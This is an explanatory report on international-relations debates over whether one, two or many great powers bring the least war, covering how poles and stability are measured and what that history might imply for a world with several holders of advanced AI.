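# Polarity and War: What Great-Power History Says About a World With Many Holders of Advanced AI

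## Why the history of great powers is cited in arguments about AI

Polarity is the number of great powers in the world at a given time, counted as one, two, or three or more. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s over which number brings the fewest wars. Writers on artificial intelligence now draw on that argument to judge whether people should expect more war, and more wealth spent on arms, if several states or firms hold very capable AI than if only one or two do. Very capable AI is so new that there is hardly any record of how its holders treat one another. Many writers treat the long history of strong states coexisting with no authority above them as the closest substitute.

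The number of future holders of advanced AI is uncertain. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, describes the AI world as bipolar because the United States and China dominate it. Of the notable AI models of 2024, forty were American, fifteen Chinese and three European. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power that trains and runs AI, and China had 15 per cent. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to help create a multipolar AI world by gaining an edge in chips, data centres, energy or talent. Segal suspects they may never catch up if the best models keep needing enormous amounts of power and capital and also begin to improve themselves.

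Firms make it harder to count the holders of advanced AI. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Segal calls Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the largest engines of AI innovation, and says the reach of technology companies is in some respects comparable to that of countries.

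Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, divides the possible outcomes into two. Under AI monotheism, one system (a singleton) ends up controlling everything. Under AI polytheism, large numbers of AIs of roughly equal power coexist, perhaps for a long time. Millidge thinks that until recently most people who discussed AI assumed a single system would win. The powers here are the AIs themselves rather than the states or firms that built them. In this report, a multipolar AI future means any world in which several independent actors hold advanced AI and none can dominate the rest, whether those actors are states, firms or the AIs themselves.

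### Anarchy, great powers and two theories of order

Anarchy, as scholars of international relations use the word, is the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements between them. It does not mean disorder. Two neighbours can trade peacefully for a century under anarchy, but neither can turn to a court with police behind it if the other breaks a treaty. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that a state under anarchy cannot be sure today's friend will not be an enemy tomorrow, and so has to look after its own safety.

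A great power is a state strong enough to defend itself against any other. Scholars also call such a state a pole, and they describe the structure of a system by the number of poles it has. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth use a stricter definition in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*. Their pole commands an especially large share of the resources that states can use to achieve their ends, and it excels in every kind: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might and competent institutions. The two definitions can classify the same state differently. During the Cold War, few analysts doubted that the Soviet Union could defend itself, but they disputed whether it excelled in all of these resources. Scholars also disagree about how to measure the shares. Under either definition, though, the standard is relative, so a state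 can stop being a great power even if its own forces don't shrink, because a rival has pulled far enough ahead.

Ikenberry and colleagues report that most scholars agree on the number of great powers in the twentieth century: four or more before 1945, two by about 1950, and one by the 1990s.

Europe before the First World War is the usual example of a multipolar system. Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary all had to watch one another, and a quarrel between any two mattered to the rest. In 1898 British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and their countries came close to war. Waltz, following the political scientist Christopher Layne, argued that the two could hardly have fought while Germany remained a threat. In 1914 all five powers went to war, with Britain and France on the same side.

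The Cold War is the modern example of a bipolar system. The United States and the Soviet Union both had allies, but each had only one rival that could threaten its survival. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the system became unipolar. In 2009 the United States accounted for about 63 per cent of the combined military spending and about 42 per cent of the combined economic output of the seven major powers that Ikenberry and colleagues compare.

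Unipolarity describes only how resources are distributed among states. Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish it from hegemony and empire, which are political relationships, because a state may hold far more power than any other and still fail to get its way. Likewise, a firm or government with the best AI model has a resource, but what it could use that resource to make others do is a separate question.

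Structural realism, founded by Waltz, is the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power explain the main patterns of war and alliance. Structural realists largely set aside whether a state is a democracy or a dictatorship and whether its leaders are wise, since even well-governed states have to worry about their neighbours; Waltz called the internal excellence of states "a brittle basis of peace". Anarchy has lasted through both peaceful and violent periods, so it cannot by itself explain why some periods have had more war than others. Within the theory, the distribution of power has to explain the difference, which is why structural realists put so much weight on the number of great powers.

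According to hegemonic stability theory, one dominant state keeps order, and that order weakens as the state declines. Its adherents usually cite Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Many structural realists expect other states to balance against a very strong one by building up their own forces or allying against it. Hegemonic stability theorists instead expect many of those states to accept its lead because they gain from the order it upholds. The years after 1991 should have been a good test, but scholars could not agree on the result. Ikenberry and colleagues note that some find the absence of balancing against American power puzzling, while others believe it had begun in a partial or early form.

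### How writers on AI use this history

Some arguments about AI draw directly on the history of great powers. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) concerns AI systems that can attack and defend computer networks with little human direction. Its geopolitical argument begins with nuclear weapons, which spread beyond their first holders despite attempts at containment. Nuclear projects were large, centralised and tightly controlled by governments. Many of the ingredients of AI, such as open-source software and off-the-shelf computing power, are easier to obtain, so the most advanced capabilities are unlikely to stay exclusive for long. The paper forecasts a global order "more fluid and unpredictable" than the bipolar stability of the Cold War or the unipolar stability that followed.

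The forecast rests on an argument about the spread of AI and on a claim about stability taken from history as though it were settled. The claim about stability has two parts, that a world with two great powers was stable and that a world with one was too. Both have serious critics among scholars of war. If either part is wrong, or if the Cold War stayed cold for some reason other than the number of great powers, the forecast loses much of its support.

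In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilising advances in AI could rupture the balance of power and make great-power conflict more likely. Nations once developed nuclear strategies to survive, and they want an equivalent for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence whose name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The proposal assumes that governments with advanced AI would respond to threats much as governments with nuclear weapons did.

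Other writers start from changes in power over time. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) takes a theory about rising states that catch up with leading ones and applies it to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws on past arms races to warn against a new one between the United States and China.

### The argument in four premises

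These writers want different policies, and few of them fully explain their reasoning from history. The argument that would justify that reasoning is roughly as follows.

1. The number of great powers affects how much war and arming there is.
2. The historical record shows the direction and size of that effect.
3. Holders of advanced AI would stand to one another as great powers do.
4. The same causes of war would operate among them.

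Conclusion: great-power history is a guide to how dangerous a multipolar AI future would be.

Political scientists can test (1) and (2) without taking any view about AI. Even if both are true, the conclusion does not follow without (3) and (4), which extend the lesson from states to the holders of a technology. History would also offer little guidance if the number of great powers had never made much difference, however closely AI holders resembled great powers.

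One difficulty with (3) is deciding how to count the holders. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer 2026) surveys great-power competition since 1800. According to a summary in the magazine India's World, Mearsheimer regards the world as multipolar since 2017, with the United States, China and Russia as the three great powers. Segal calls the AI world bipolar and does not list Russia even among the middle AI powers. The world may therefore be multipolar in the ordinary sense and bipolar in AI, and anyone applying the historical record has to decide which count matters. Including firms makes the choice harder still, because firms, unlike great powers, normally have a government above them.

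As for (4), much depends on whether AI is one more weapon or something that changes the terms on which states deal with one another. Waltz drew this distinction for nuclear weapons. He argued that they decisively changed how some states provide for their security, but that structural realism still applied because states still had no common authority over them. By the same reasoning, the theory would still apply if AI could find flaws in an enemy's software or design better missiles.

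Structural realists start from the premise that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them, and advanced AI might change that. *freeing thucydides*, a speculative online post, raises the possibility that actors who cannot tell which of them would win a contest could use AIs to negotiate a settlement, and that the AIs would supply the enforcement earlier treaties lacked. Waltz accepted that the past would stop being a guide to the future if the international system were transformed. Whether AI could transform it in this way is an open question, but the possibility is a reason to examine the causes of war one by one, since some may survive the change and others may not.

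Deutsch and Singer (1964) were less confident than Waltz about new weapons. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, they warned in a note that their argument about the number of powers left out the effects of any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. A reader who expects AI to bring such a change cannot apply their conclusion without further argument.

The historical record on (1) and (2) is harder to interpret than it looks. According to India's World, Mearsheimer finds nine great-power wars (wars with great powers on opposite sides) in the multipolar period from 1800 to 1945, or about one every sixteen years. At that rate, the Cold War, from 1945 to 1991, would have brought about three, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The difference could be because two great powers are safer than many, or because the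 two superpowers had nuclear weapons for nearly all of that time, which the earlier great powers did not. Comparing dates cannot separate these explanations.

War and arming do not always go together. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, American military spending averaged nearly 10 per cent of national output over the peak Cold War years of 1950 to 1970, compared with roughly 4 per cent in 2009. The superpowers kept the peace between them at great expense. Someone who worries mainly about a catastrophic war between AI holders might therefore prefer a different number of holders than someone who worries mainly about waste.

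Scholars have argued for systems with many great powers, with two, and with one. Deutsch and Singer expected wars to become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards several. Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued for two, and Haas (1970) noted that Waltz could point to the relative peace since the Second World War. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one great power is both durable and peaceful, provided that the United States stays involved.

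## How great powers are counted and peace is measured

Scholars who disagree about whether a world with one, two or many great powers is safest do not always count the same states as great powers or mean the same thing by peace. They can therefore classify the same decades differently, and some of their disagreement comes from these definitions rather than from the history.

### Ranking states and setting thresholds

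Waltz counted great powers by ranking states on all their capabilities together, including population, territory, military strength and political stability, so one outstanding strength is not enough. Qatar, for example, is extremely rich per head, but its roughly 300,000 citizens could not supply a large army. Waltz thought common sense could usually settle which states belonged in the top rank. That works when a wide gap separates the strongest states from the rest. Without such a gap, careful analysts can draw the line in different places, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

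Thresholds are a more explicit way to classify systems. *Assumption Testing*, a 2023 paper from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, describes a common version. A system is unipolar if one state holds half of its power resources, bipolar if two states together hold half, and multipolar if it takes three or more to reach half. An analyst has to apply these tests in order, because a state that holds half by itself also passes the two-state test when paired with any other.

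The result still depends on the resource measured. In 2009, the United States accounted for 63 per cent of the seven major powers' combined military spending, which meets the test for a single pole, but 42 per cent of their combined economic output, which does not. Both shares would be lower if measured against the world total.

Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, classed a system as bipolar in power when the two strongest states held more than 50 per cent of great-power capabilities. Under this rule, a system with three great powers is always bipolar, because the top two hold at least two thirds of the capabilities. A system with four is bipolar unless all four are equally strong. In practice, then, a system can be multipolar only if it has five or more great powers and the top two are not far ahead.

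Wayman's shares came from the Correlates of War Project, which the political scientist J. David Singer founded at the University of Michigan in the 1960s to collect data on wars and their possible causes. Its capability data cover military personnel and spending, energy consumption, iron and steel production, and population. The project combines these measures into an index of each state's share of the world total. The Stimson Center objects that steel and population mattered greatly in twentieth-century mechanised warfare but are a poor guide to technologically advanced forces.

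Some scholars prefer to measure power by national income, since a rich state can build an army if it has time. The United States had only the nineteenth-largest military in 1939, but within about five years it had the most powerful. Income can mislead too, because a large population adds to total output but also has to be fed, clothed and governed. The political scientist Michael Beckley therefore multiplies output by output per head to give more weight to efficient economies.

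### Measuring inequality among the powers

A threshold sorts systems into two or three boxes and discards the differences within each box. Ray and Singer (1973), in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, proposed a continuous index instead. They wanted to compare years in which the number of major powers differed, so they needed a score with the same range whatever that number was. Their index is the standard deviation of the powers' shares divided by the largest standard deviation possible for that number of powers. It simplifies to:

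concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]

Here N is the number of powers, and each share is one power's fraction of the group's total capabilities. The index is 0 when all shares are equal and 1 when one power holds all the capabilities.

If two of five powers hold 40 per cent each and the other three hold 6.7 per cent each, the squared shares add up to about 0.333. Subtracting one fifth leaves 0.133, dividing by four fifths gives 0.167, and the square root is 0.41. The table compares this case with three others and also shows the top-two share that Wayman used.

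| Shares of the powers (per cent) | Concentration index | Top-two share |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0 | 40% |
| 40, 40, 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 0.41 | 80% |
| 80, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.75 | 85% |
| 50, 50 | 0 | 100% |

A system of only two equal powers gets the same concentration score as a system of five equal powers. The index therefore measures how unequal the powers are, not how many there are, so it can't be used to count poles. The top-two share clearly separates five equal powers from two dominant ones, but it barely separates two dominant powers (80 per cent) from one (85 per cent).

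Economists who study markets often use the unadjusted sum of squared shares, which does vary with the number of powers. It is 0.5 for two equal powers and 0.2 for five. Ray and Singer knew this but standardised the measure, arguing that scores from systems of different sizes would otherwise not be comparable.

The choice of which states to include also affects the index. If an analyst lists two equal powers and nobody else, the score is 0. If the analyst adds three states with almost no power, the score rises to about 0.61, although the two strong states hold almost the same share of power as before. Ray and Singer regarded this kind of rise as correct, because a smaller proportion of the members now holds the same power. An analyst trying to tell two poles from five therefore has to settle the list of great powers before calculating the index.

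The two measures mostly moved together from 1815 to 1965. Wayman reports a correlation of 0.90 between them, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the choice of measure probably changes few conclusions about that period as a whole. It matters more when one state is far ahead of the second-strongest, as the United States was after 1991.

The choice of measure also affects how AI is classified. Segal puts the United States' share of computing power at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. The top-two share is therefore 90 per cent, which fits Segal's view of the AI world as bipolar. Under the half-share threshold, it is unipolar because the United States alone holds more than half. If three other holders split the remaining 10 per cent equally, the concentration index would be about 0.70, much closer to the table's case of one dominant power than to its case of two.

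In *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power*, Mansfield (1993) argued that scholars had relied too heavily on polarity and should treat concentration as a separate feature of the distribution of power. In markets, for example, two industries can each have five firms, but in one of them a single firm may make nearly all the sales. Researchers still use the Ray and Singer calculation. International Futures, a forecasting model at the University of Denver, computes four versions of it as an alternative to labels such as bipolar and multipolar.

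### Strong states and opposed blocs

These measures all concern strength, but "bipolar" has also long meant a world divided into two hostile camps, which can happen however many strong states there are. Wayman separated the two meanings. Power polarity describes how capabilities are distributed, while alliance polarity, which Wayman calls cluster polarity, describes how far states are grouped into opposed blocs. In the extreme form of alliance bipolarity, every state is on better terms with all the members of its own bloc than with any member of the other, and no state lies between the two blocs.

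Either kind of power polarity can occur with either kind of alliance polarity. Wayman illustrated the four combinations with Europe since 1919, counting the United States as part of the European system.

| | Alignments spread out | Two opposed blocs |
|---|---|---|
| **Several great powers** | Between the First World War and Hitler's rise | Second World War |
| **Two great powers** | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

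During the Second World War nearly every important state belonged to one of two coalitions, yet Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed one another to defeat the Axis. By the early 1950s two states were far more powerful than the rest, and each led a tight bloc. Twenty years later they were still far more powerful, but their blocs had loosened. Wayman thought this loosening was much clearer in trade and economic ties than in formal alliances.

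The distinction between strength and alignments narrows Waltz's dispute with Deutsch and Singer. Waltz's case for two great powers is mainly about strength, while a good part of Deutsch and Singer's case for several is about alignments, since a state has reasons to hold back when its opponent on one issue is its partner on another. Both could be right, and Wayman found some support for each.

To measure alliance polarity, Wayman defined a bloc as a set of major powers that all have defence pacts with one another. Each bloc counts as one pole, as does each major power outside any bloc, and the index is the number of poles divided by the number of major powers. If five major powers form one bloc of three and another of two, there are two poles and the index is 0.4. If there are no blocs, the index is 1. The index was lowest just before the First World War and during the Cold War. Its correlation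 with the top-two share from 1815 to 1965 was 0.01, so the distribution of power was almost unrelated to how far the major powers had formed blocs.

Other scholars measure blocs differently and get very different results. By Wayman's index, the 1950s were the decade of greatest alliance bipolarity since the Napoleonic Wars. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had counted clusters among all states, not only the major powers, and by that count the 1950s were among the four decades with the most alliance multipolarity, partly because many new states became independent. He also counted the possible pairings between clusters. In 1960, one of the eleven clusters consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and it raised the number of pairings from 45 to 55, as much as NATO did. Wayman doubted that such minor groupings had much to do with war among the major powers. That seems right for a study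 of great-power war, though a study of all wars might have reason to include them.

Wayman also used "unipolar" to mean a system in which no states are hostile enough to fear one another, whereas most scholars use it for a system in which one state is far stronger than the rest, whether or not the others fear it. Under Wayman's definition, whether the world was unipolar after 1991 would depend on how hostile states were to one another, not on how strong the United States was.

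### Disagreements over which periods were bipolar

Most scholars call the Cold War bipolar, and many, including Mearsheimer, treat the whole period from 1815 to 1945 as multipolar. Under Wayman's 50 per cent rule, however, the system was multipolar in power for only 34 per cent of the time between 1815 and 1965 and bipolar for the rest, about a hundred years. At most about twenty of those bipolar years can fall after 1945, so about eighty must fall before then.

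Israeli (2019), in *International Relations Theory of War*, reaches a similar result by a different method. Most realists define great powers by military and economic strength, and Israeli adds territory. Israeli codes 1816 to 1848, 1871 to 1909, and 1946 to 1991 as bipolar, 1849 to 1870 and 1910 to 1945 as multipolar, and 1992 to 2016 as unipolar. On this count, 118 of the 201 years were bipolar and 58 were multipolar.

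These choices can change how dangerous multipolarity appears, even when the facts about each war stay the same. The Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War and both world wars all began in years that Israeli codes as multipolar. Mearsheimer's multipolar period includes the same wars, but also 72 more years, from 1816 to 1848 and from 1871 to 1909, when Europe's great powers did not fight one another. Counting those years as bipolar raises the number of wars per multipolar year and gives bipolarity a long record of peace within Europe. An analyst who draws the boundaries this way needs a reason that does not depend on when the wars happened.

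Scholars also disagree about how to classify single years. The Stimson Center notes that three analyses variously classify the world of 1919 as unipolar, as balanced multipolar (several powers of roughly similar strength) and as unbalanced multipolar (several powers, with a few clearly ahead). Nilsson (2021), in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, addressed this problem by testing five measures of polarity against the same wars, which at least shows whether a result depends on one scholar's coding.

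Scholars disagree just as much about the present, even though they have far better data for it. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was neither bipolar nor multipolar. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* also classes the system as unipolar, because of the global military primacy of the United States. Øystein Tunsjø calls it bipolar because no third state comes close to the United States and China in power. The Stimson Center describes it as unbalanced multipolarity, citing the economic gains of middle powers. Mearsheimer counts three great powers, which makes the world multipolar on the usual definition, but some scholars treat three as a separate category, tripolarity, because any two of the powers can ally against the third.

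Much of this disagreement is about what a pole has to be able to do. Russia's nuclear arsenal makes it a great power if the test is whether a state can defend itself against any other, but its economy rules it out if a great power must excel in every kind of resource. The defensive test would also seem to include Britain and France, which have nuclear forces designed to survive an attack, yet hardly anyone lists them as poles today. Anyone who applies great-power history to AI has to find out which test was used to classify past cases and use the same test for the present one.

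### What "stable" can mean

Peace is as hard to measure as the number of powers. Deutsch and Singer defined a system's stability as the probability that it keeps its essential characteristics, no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. They defined an individual state's stability as the probability that it keeps its independence and territory without having to fight for survival.

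A system can meet some parts of this definition and fail others. The First World War was a large-scale war, and Austria-Hungary did not survive it, but several great powers remained afterwards and none dominated the others, so the multipolar structure lasted. When the Cold War ended, the bipolar structure disappeared and the Soviet Union broke up, but the superpowers did not go to war with each other. Whether the bipolar system counts as more stable than the multipolar one therefore depends on whether avoiding war matters more than preserving the structure.

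Waltz (1993), in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, distinguished peace from durability. He argued that multipolarity was prone to war but very durable, since almost any event would leave several great powers standing and only the Second World War had ended it. He considered bipolarity more peaceful but less durable. Israeli also distinguishes stability from durability, and attributes the end of the multipolar system in 1945 to the total defeat of Germany and Japan, and the end of the bipolar system to the Soviet Union's economic exhaustion.

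Deutsch and Singer's definition of stability requires that no nation become dominant, so a system that turns unipolar counts as unstable even if no war follows. Wohlforth's claim that a world with one great power is stable makes sense only if stability means durability and peace.

A system can be called peaceful because its wars are rare, small or short, and it can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A century with ten border wars that kill 2,000 people each has more wars than a century with a single war that kills ten million, but most people would rather live in the first. Nilsson studied how long wars last because earlier work on polarity had given it little attention.

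### What counts as a war, and how large it was

The Correlates of War Project currently counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths among combatants within twelve months. Earlier versions of the rule differed. According to *HCD codebook v1*, the guide to another conflict dataset, the version published in 2000 counted deaths over the whole war when states fought each other, but year by year when a state fought an opponent outside the state system, as in many colonial wars. A conflict that killed 600 soldiers in each of two years would count as a war under the cumulative rule but not under the annual one.

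Other datasets use different cut-offs. The Uppsala and Oslo data on conflicts since 1945 include any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year and set the threshold for a war at 1,000. Jason Lyall's Project Mars, which covers conventional warfare, uses a cut-off of 500. The choice does not affect whether a world war is counted, but it matters for clashes that stay limited, such as the fighting between Soviet and Chinese troops on the Ussuri river in 1969, which the Correlates of War Project does not list as a war. Any threshold based on deaths misses crises that came close to war and then passed, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was among the most dangerous moments of the Cold War.

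Wayman measured the size of wars in nation-months, the total number of months that all participating states spent at war. A six-month war between two states comes to 12 nation-months, and a four-year war among five states comes to 240. Wayman measured the system's polarity roughly every five years and added up the nation-months of war over the next five years.

Nation-months are easier to establish for the nineteenth century than reliable death tolls, but they are a crude measure of destruction. A month on the Western Front in the quiet winter of 1939 to 1940 counts as much as a month of the Battle of the Somme. The measure also depends on how many great powers are available to fight. A four-year war can produce at most 96 nation-months among the great powers in a system with two of them, and 384 in a system with eight. Some link between multipolarity and large wars is therefore built into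 the measure. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose, because a war among eight great powers is larger than a war between two.

Studies also differ in whose wars they count. Wayman counted wars between major and minor powers as well as wars among the major powers, so he included the Russo-Turkish War of 1877 to 1878, in which only Russia was a great power. The Korean War is harder to classify because American and Chinese troops fought each other there from 1950 to 1953, and studies disagree about whether China was a great power. The Correlates of War Project lists China as a major power from 1950, which means the Cold War included a great-power war. Those who count only two great powers in that period do not classify the Korean War as one.

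## Whether two great powers are safer than many

Waltz agreed with Deutsch and Singer that when a system has more great powers, each has less attention to spare for any one of the others. Waltz expected distracted governments to misjudge threats and stumble into war, while Deutsch and Singer expected them to be slower to turn a quarrel into a war. Much of the case for two great powers rests on the first expectation, and much of the case for many rests on the second.

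### Waltz's case for two

Waltz set out the case in the 1964 article, expanded it in a 1979 book, *Theory of International Politics*, and condensed it in a 1988 essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*. His argument concerns how well governments manage disputes, which he thought anarchy would produce whatever the number of powers.

1. When there are only two great powers, each can protect itself with its own resources and does not depend on allies.
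2. Each knows that the other is its main threat and that nobody else will deal with that threat for it.
3. Both therefore respond quickly to each other's moves, and their typical mistake is to respond too strongly. With several great powers, the typical mistake is to misjudge who will fight.
4. Responding too strongly does less harm than misjudging who will fight.

Conclusion: great-power war is less likely with two great powers than with several.

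Waltz supported (1) by comparing 1914 with 1956. In 1914 the partners in each European alliance were about equally strong, so each needed the others, and the weakest or most reckless could draw the rest into war. Germany had to back Austria-Hungary because it would have been alone in the middle of Europe if that empire broke up. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal and hoped that the United States would have to go along. Instead, the United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because they depended on it for their security far more than it depended on them.

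Waltz argued that a state able to change allies easily has little freedom in its strategy, because it has to satisfy its present partners and also appeal to those it may need next. The superpowers' allies mostly had nowhere else to go, so the superpowers could plan mainly with each other in mind.

The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 is a harder case for (1). The United States supplied Israel, and the Soviet Union supplied Egypt and Syria. When Israeli troops encircled an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might act alone, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world. Neither superpower depended on its clients for survival, yet both took risks for them. The United States then pressed Israel to let supplies through to the trapped army. Self-reliance allowed the superpowers to restrain their clients, but it did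 not make them do so early.

Waltz argued in a 1964 article that with two world powers there are no peripheries, because a gain for one anywhere looks like a loss for the other. In 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could describe the Czechoslovak crisis as a quarrel in a faraway country, but Waltz thought President Truman could not have said the same of Korea in 1950.

Korea also shows the limits of this clarity, because the governments involved knew who their enemies were but not where those enemies would choose to fight. In a speech in January 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. Five months later North Korea invaded with Stalin's approval, and American troops came to the South's defence. Historians dispute how much Acheson's speech mattered, but Stalin had hoped to avoid American intervention.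 That autumn American leaders misjudged China's willingness to fight.

Waltz even found the absence of crises more worrying than their presence when interests conflict, since a crisis means that one state is resisting a change another is trying to make. Mearsheimer (1990), who also prefers two great powers, defined stability in *Back to the Future* as the absence of both wars and major crises. The Berlin blockade of 1948 to 1949 therefore counts as instability under Mearsheimer's definition, although Waltz's view would make it a sign of healthy vigilance.

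### Overreaction and the Cuban missile crisis

Waltz called overreaction the lesser evil because at worst it leads to spending on unnecessary arms and possibly to limited wars. Those wars were limited for the superpowers, but the Korean War killed roughly two to three million people, most of them Korean. Anyone who cares about the total number of deaths, and not only about war between great powers, has to take such wars into account.

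The Cuban missile crisis is a more serious problem for (4). In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. On 27 October Soviet air defences in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's permission. The same day American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

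A defender of Waltz can point out that both leaders looked for a way out in 1962, which fits his claim that when two hostile states overshadow all others, the rewards for a calculated response are clearest and the penalties for recklessness are greatest. But the crisis could have ended in nuclear war, which is much worse than wasted money and a limited war. So his argument needs the premise that overreaction between two great powers seldom leads to war between them. One crisis that ended well is weak evidence for that.

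The Cuban missile crisis also makes it harder to treat miscalculation as mainly a problem of having many powers. Khrushchev had expected to install the missiles secretly and then have Kennedy accept them. Seventeen years into the Cold War, he misjudged his opponent's resolve, which is one of the mistakes that bipolarity is supposed to make rarer.

Waltz's other arguments do not depend on this ranking of mistakes. In 1964 he argued that two states far ahead of the rest can absorb changes that would upset a system of closer rivals. The Communist victory in China in 1949, for example, brought the world's most populous country to the Soviet side without overturning the balance between the superpowers. In his 1988 essay he added that very large states depend less on foreign trade, so two of them have less to dispute and can leave each other alone if they wish. This was true of the United States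 and the Soviet Union, but the United States and China built up an enormous trade with each other, so two leading powers can also be closely tied. By 1988 Waltz did not think bipolarity alone could explain the long peace between the superpowers, and he gave much of the credit to nuclear weapons.

### Being dragged into war and leaving others to resist

With several great powers, allies can make two opposite mistakes. In chain-ganging, states tie themselves together so tightly that one can drag the rest into a war. In buck-passing, each state leaves it to another to stop an aggressor, and nobody stops it in time. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, objected that Waltz's theory predicts that several powers will be prone to one of these mistakes but doesn't predict which one. This is a serious weakness, because a theory that allows for both can explain almost any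 alliance failure after the fact.

Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder proposed that whether a state joins an ally's war or leaves the fighting to others depends on whether its leaders believe that attackers or defenders have the advantage. If attackers can win quickly, the ally may collapse before help arrives, so the state has to commit itself at once. If defenders can hold out, it can wait.

Europe's leaders before 1914 mostly expected attackers to win quickly. In March 1910 the French military attaché in Berlin wrote that the armies near the frontier would probably decide a war within twenty or thirty days of mobilisation. A Russian government that shared this view could not wait to see how France fared before acting. In the late 1930s many leaders instead expected defenders to hold out. Chamberlain believed that defenders had the advantage, though not every British official agreed, and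 Stalin expected Britain and France to resist Germany for a long time. Stalin made a non-aggression pact with Hitler in August 1939. Germany defeated France in about six weeks in 1940 and invaded the Soviet Union the following year.

The leaders were largely wrong both times, since defenders turned out to be very strong in 1914 and German attackers very effective in 1940. Europe had several great powers in both periods, so their number cannot explain why alliances were too tight in the first and too loose in the second. It may still explain why both mistakes were possible. When there are only two great powers, neither can rely on a third to stop the other.

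The two cases do not fit the theory perfectly. Christensen and Snyder admitted in a note that a failure of deterrence also played some part in 1914, and that firm early threats might not have stopped Hitler. Germany also gave Austria-Hungary a "blank check" in its dispute with Serbia, as Wayman points out. If German leaders were willing to risk a European war for their own reasons, it is misleading to say that a weaker ally dragged them into it.

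### Several powers of unequal strength

In 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Mearsheimer considered what would happen if both superpowers pulled their forces out of central Europe. Europe's major powers would then be Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy. He expected this Europe to be much more prone to war than it had been since 1945, though probably less violent than in the first half of the century. The forecast did not get a fair test because, although the Soviet Union broke up, American forces stayed in Europe and NATO survived.

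Three reasons supported the forecast. With more great powers, there are more pairs that could fight. Deterrence is harder, because two states can gang up on a third, or a strong one can bully a weak one. Governments also make more mistakes about who will stand firm and who will join which side, partly because friends and enemies keep changing. Two rivals that face each other for decades learn how far they can push, but new rivals have to work out those limits again.

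Mearsheimer gave several reasons why other states often unite against an aggressor too late. They may lack a common border with the aggressor, hope that an ally will confront it for them, or think they are not among its targets. They may also hope that two dangerous neighbours will exhaust each other. Even a willing coalition takes time to negotiate, and the aggressor may attack before it is ready. With only two great powers, each has to rely mainly on building up its own forces, which it controls more fully than it controls an ally.

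Mearsheimer thought both the number of powers and the inequality among them mattered. He considered unbalanced multipolarity most dangerous when one state is clearly ahead, because that state may hope to isolate the others and defeat them one at a time. His examples run from the Habsburg rulers Charles V and Philip II through Louis XIV and Napoleon to Germany in both world wars. The key measure is the ratio of the strongest state's power to that of its nearest competitor. He expected this ratio to be closer to one in a bipolar system, because the second state has no large ally and must catch up by its own efforts.

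This addition helps explain the two long stretches without a major war in Mearsheimer's multipolar period (1815 to 1853 and 1871 to 1914). Mearsheimer attributed them mainly to the rough equality of the powers. That explanation reconciles the two periods with his theory but weakens the claim that fewer great powers are safer, because it implies that several well-matched powers can stay at peace for about forty years. Mearsheimer replied that relations worsened towards the end of both periods, while the Cold War became steadily more stable.

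These arguments may not apply to a system with exactly three great powers. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that such a system probably has distinctive features, and notes that scholars have studied it little because there is no modern example. If today's great powers are the United States, China and Russia, there is therefore even less history to draw on than if there are two or five.

Mearsheimer admitted that no study had found conclusive evidence for either side and that the case rested mainly on deduction. The Stimson Center later complained that people argue about which system is emerging but often don't state their assumptions about which is more dangerous. It also complained that policymakers tend to favour the system they think best for the United States.

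### Cross-cutting ties and divided attention

Deutsch and Singer counted pairs of powers, as Mearsheimer did. A group of n powers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is one pair for two powers, three for three and ten for five. Mearsheimer treated each pair as a place where a war could start, while Deutsch and Singer treated it as an opportunity for dealings of every kind, including trade and cooperation.

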